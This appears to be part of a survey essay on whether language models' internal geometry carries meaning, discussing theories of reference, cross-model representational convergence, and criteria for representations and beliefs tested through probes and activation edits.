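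A language model has had no direct causal contact with coconuts, but some of the people who wrote its training text have. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most of us know about enriched uranium. We have only heard or read about it, but our thoughts are still about uranium. But Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is an unreliable sign that a coconut is nearby.

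Their main example of selection is fine-tuning on human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. Suppose an internal state persists through this training because it indicates that a city is in France, which helps the model answer correctly. The state then has the function of indicating French cities, and it misrepresents Kyoto as French if it occurs in response to "Kyoto".

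The ranking, however, depends on what people believe. If the rankers think that bats are blind, training rewards the model for saying so. Training might therefore select states that track people's opinions about bats rather than facts about bats. Most opinions about simple facts are true, so opinions and facts are as hard to separate here as they were for truth directions. The argument also needs evidence that training kept a particular state because of the information it carried. Rising scores for answers don't show which states were responsible.

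In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained on lists of Othello moves learns to track the board. Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas sentences about coconuts don't determine where the coconuts are.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory data is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. The model would have far richer information than a language model, but it would still only be predicting recordings of other people's contact with the world. In their view, meaning depends on whether training selects a model's internal states for carrying information about the world.

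Other philosophers look for reference in the history of words instead of the history of vectors. On the causal theory of reference, a name refers to whatever its past use connects it to, so I can refer to the mathematician Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, applies this theory to language models, and Mandelkern and Linzen also argue that models may inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects both this approach and the appeal to conceptual roles, on the grounds that meaningful words require the right kind of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have.

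If Koch is right, the words in a model's output can refer to things regardless of the model's internal geometry. If two models had the same outputs and training history but very different vectors, their words would refer equally well. The theory may therefore explain how the words have meaning without showing that the geometry has any.

### Do different models find the same geometry?

If models with different designs and training data all arrived at the same geometry, something outside the models would have to explain it. In their 2024 paper *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence includes a comparison between image models and language models. For each captioned image, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and the caption's ten nearest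 neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two lists had in common.

The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with 1,000 images, but it means that more than eight of the ten neighbours typically differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise or whether the models represent the images and captions quite differently.

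In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported a stronger kind of agreement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They learned to translate vectors from one text-embedding model into the space of another without any matched pairs. The octopus faced the same kind of puzzle with the lamps, and translation would be impossible if the two arrangements fitted together equally well in many ways. But both models process text, so the method links their vectors to each other and not to the things the text describes.

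*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models place mentions of the same person or thing close together. The AUC was about 0.9 when different things shared a name and about 0.8 when one thing had several names, both well above fastText, and the arrangements were similar across models. The paper interprets these results as evidence that models converge on the structure of the world. But articles about Paris in France and Paris in Texas also use different words, so models trained on similar text could converge on these differences in wording without converging on anything beyond the text.

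Yao and colleagues object here, as they did to the linear representation hypothesis, that nobody has specified when two representations count as the same. Suppose two models each represent 500 sentences with vectors of 768 numbers, and the 500 vectors in each model are linearly independent. Some invertible linear map then takes every vector in one model exactly to its counterpart in the other, whatever the sentences mean. If any such map is allowed, convergence on these sentences is guaranteed, which is a version of Newman's problem. If all distances have to match exactly, models of different sizes will generally fail. Existing comparisons use criteria between these two extremes, and their results also depend on which inputs the researchers choose.

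The agreement between image and language models is harder to attribute to shared text, so it is better evidence that the world shapes both geometries. However, the agreement could also partly reflect people's choices about what to photograph and write about. Even if the world does shape both geometries, that satisfies only the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, because it doesn't show that training selected either geometry for carrying information about the world.

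### Criteria for a representation

Researchers don't need a complete theory of meaning to test more modest claims. Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. For a pattern of activity in a model to represent a property,

- the pattern must carry information about the property
- the model must use this information to perform its task
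- it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property

A probe can test whether an embedding contains some information, and erasing that information can test whether the model uses it. Researchers can test for misrepresentation by changing the pattern so that it indicates the wrong value, then checking whether the model behaves as if that value were correct. The table applies these criteria to four of the best-known findings, using evidence from several models.

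| Finding | Carries information | Model uses it | Can misrepresent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse-tree subspace | Yes, about most links | Uncertain: Tucker and colleagues' edits changed BERT's predictions, but they used a three-layer probe instead of a linear one | Not shown: a probe can link a verb to the wrong noun without the model making that mistake |
| Relation maps | Yes for capitals, hardly at all for chief executives | Partly shown: edits based on the map change the model's answer | Yes, after an edit: GPT-J gives a country another country's capital |
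| Truth directions | Yes for simple statements, though perhaps about common belief | Partly shown: adding the direction changes the model's verdicts | Yes, after an edit: Llama 2 13B shifts towards calling false translations true |
| Gender directions | Yes for pairs such as "king" and "queen" | Probably, in hiring: equalising positions on the direction nearly closed the gaps | Uncertain: Dutch "plumber" can lie on the male side when the plumber is a woman, but the effect on the model's output is unknown |

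"Partly shown" means that edits change the output, but nobody has shown that the model relies on the pattern when processing ordinary text. For relation maps, the evidence of misrepresentation also comes only from edits. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J got right, so they couldn't check whether a map also reproduces the model's mistakes. A stronger test would be to take a fact the model gets wrong, check that the map gives the same wrong answer, and see whether correcting the embedding corrects the output.

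The evidence that models use the structure probes find is weakest for the parse-tree subspace, although the information in it isn't arbitrary. Vigneaux and colleagues grouped grammatical relations by how the probe's accuracy changed with the distance between the words. Relations headed by verbs mostly fell into different groups from those in which a function word modifies a noun, even though the probe was trained without relation labels. A model could still produce such groups as a by-product of predicting words, without using the distances between vectors as a tree.

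Meeting all three criteria may not settle which property a pattern represents. Zhou copied the embedding at the end of a question about one list of facts into a run where the model had to answer a question about a second list. When the two questions were about facts in different positions, the model often answered with the fact from the second list that was in the first question's position. It did so in 80.9% of cases for Qwen, 72.0% for Gemma and 51.3% for Llama. The model behaved as if someone had asked a different question, which is a clear case of induced misrepresentation.

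Zhou's lists with two people in one fact showed that the embedding mostly represents the position of the fact. Lists with one person per fact would have suggested that it represents the person in the question. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more general possibility that models track features of the world that don't correspond to any human concept. A probe trained on human labels would then find the nearest human concept, and if its accuracy was good, we could miss the difference.

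### Criteria for a belief

A truth direction might represent something about statements without representing what the model believes. In their 2024 paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation is usually right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. It needn't be right about everything, since beliefs can be false. Truth directions do well on simple facts about cities. But fitting a probe to true and false labels favours a direction that tracks the truth over one that tracks the model's mistakes, so researchers have to look at cases where the model is wrong to find its beliefs.

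Coherence means that the representation roughly respects logic and probability. If the model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" no more than 0.9. Some truth probes fail this standard on negated statements. Meeting it is only weak evidence of belief, because a probe for an unrelated property, such as whether a question mentions an animal, can be just as consistent. Burns and colleagues fitted their probes to be consistent, so the consistency of those probes isn't independent evidence of belief.

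Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects. Truth directions only partly meet this standard. They transfer between topics, but much less well to statements that take several steps to check, and they change with the wording of the prompt. If a model has no beliefs about statements it can't check, that would explain the failures on statements with several steps, but not why the wording around a simple fact matters so much.

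A model uses a representation if that representation helps explain what the model does. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that models use a truth direction for prompts about whether a translation is true. A belief should have wider effects. If adding the direction to a model's representation of the statement that a bridge is closed makes the model accept the statement, the model should also recommend another route, even when nobody asks whether the statement is true.
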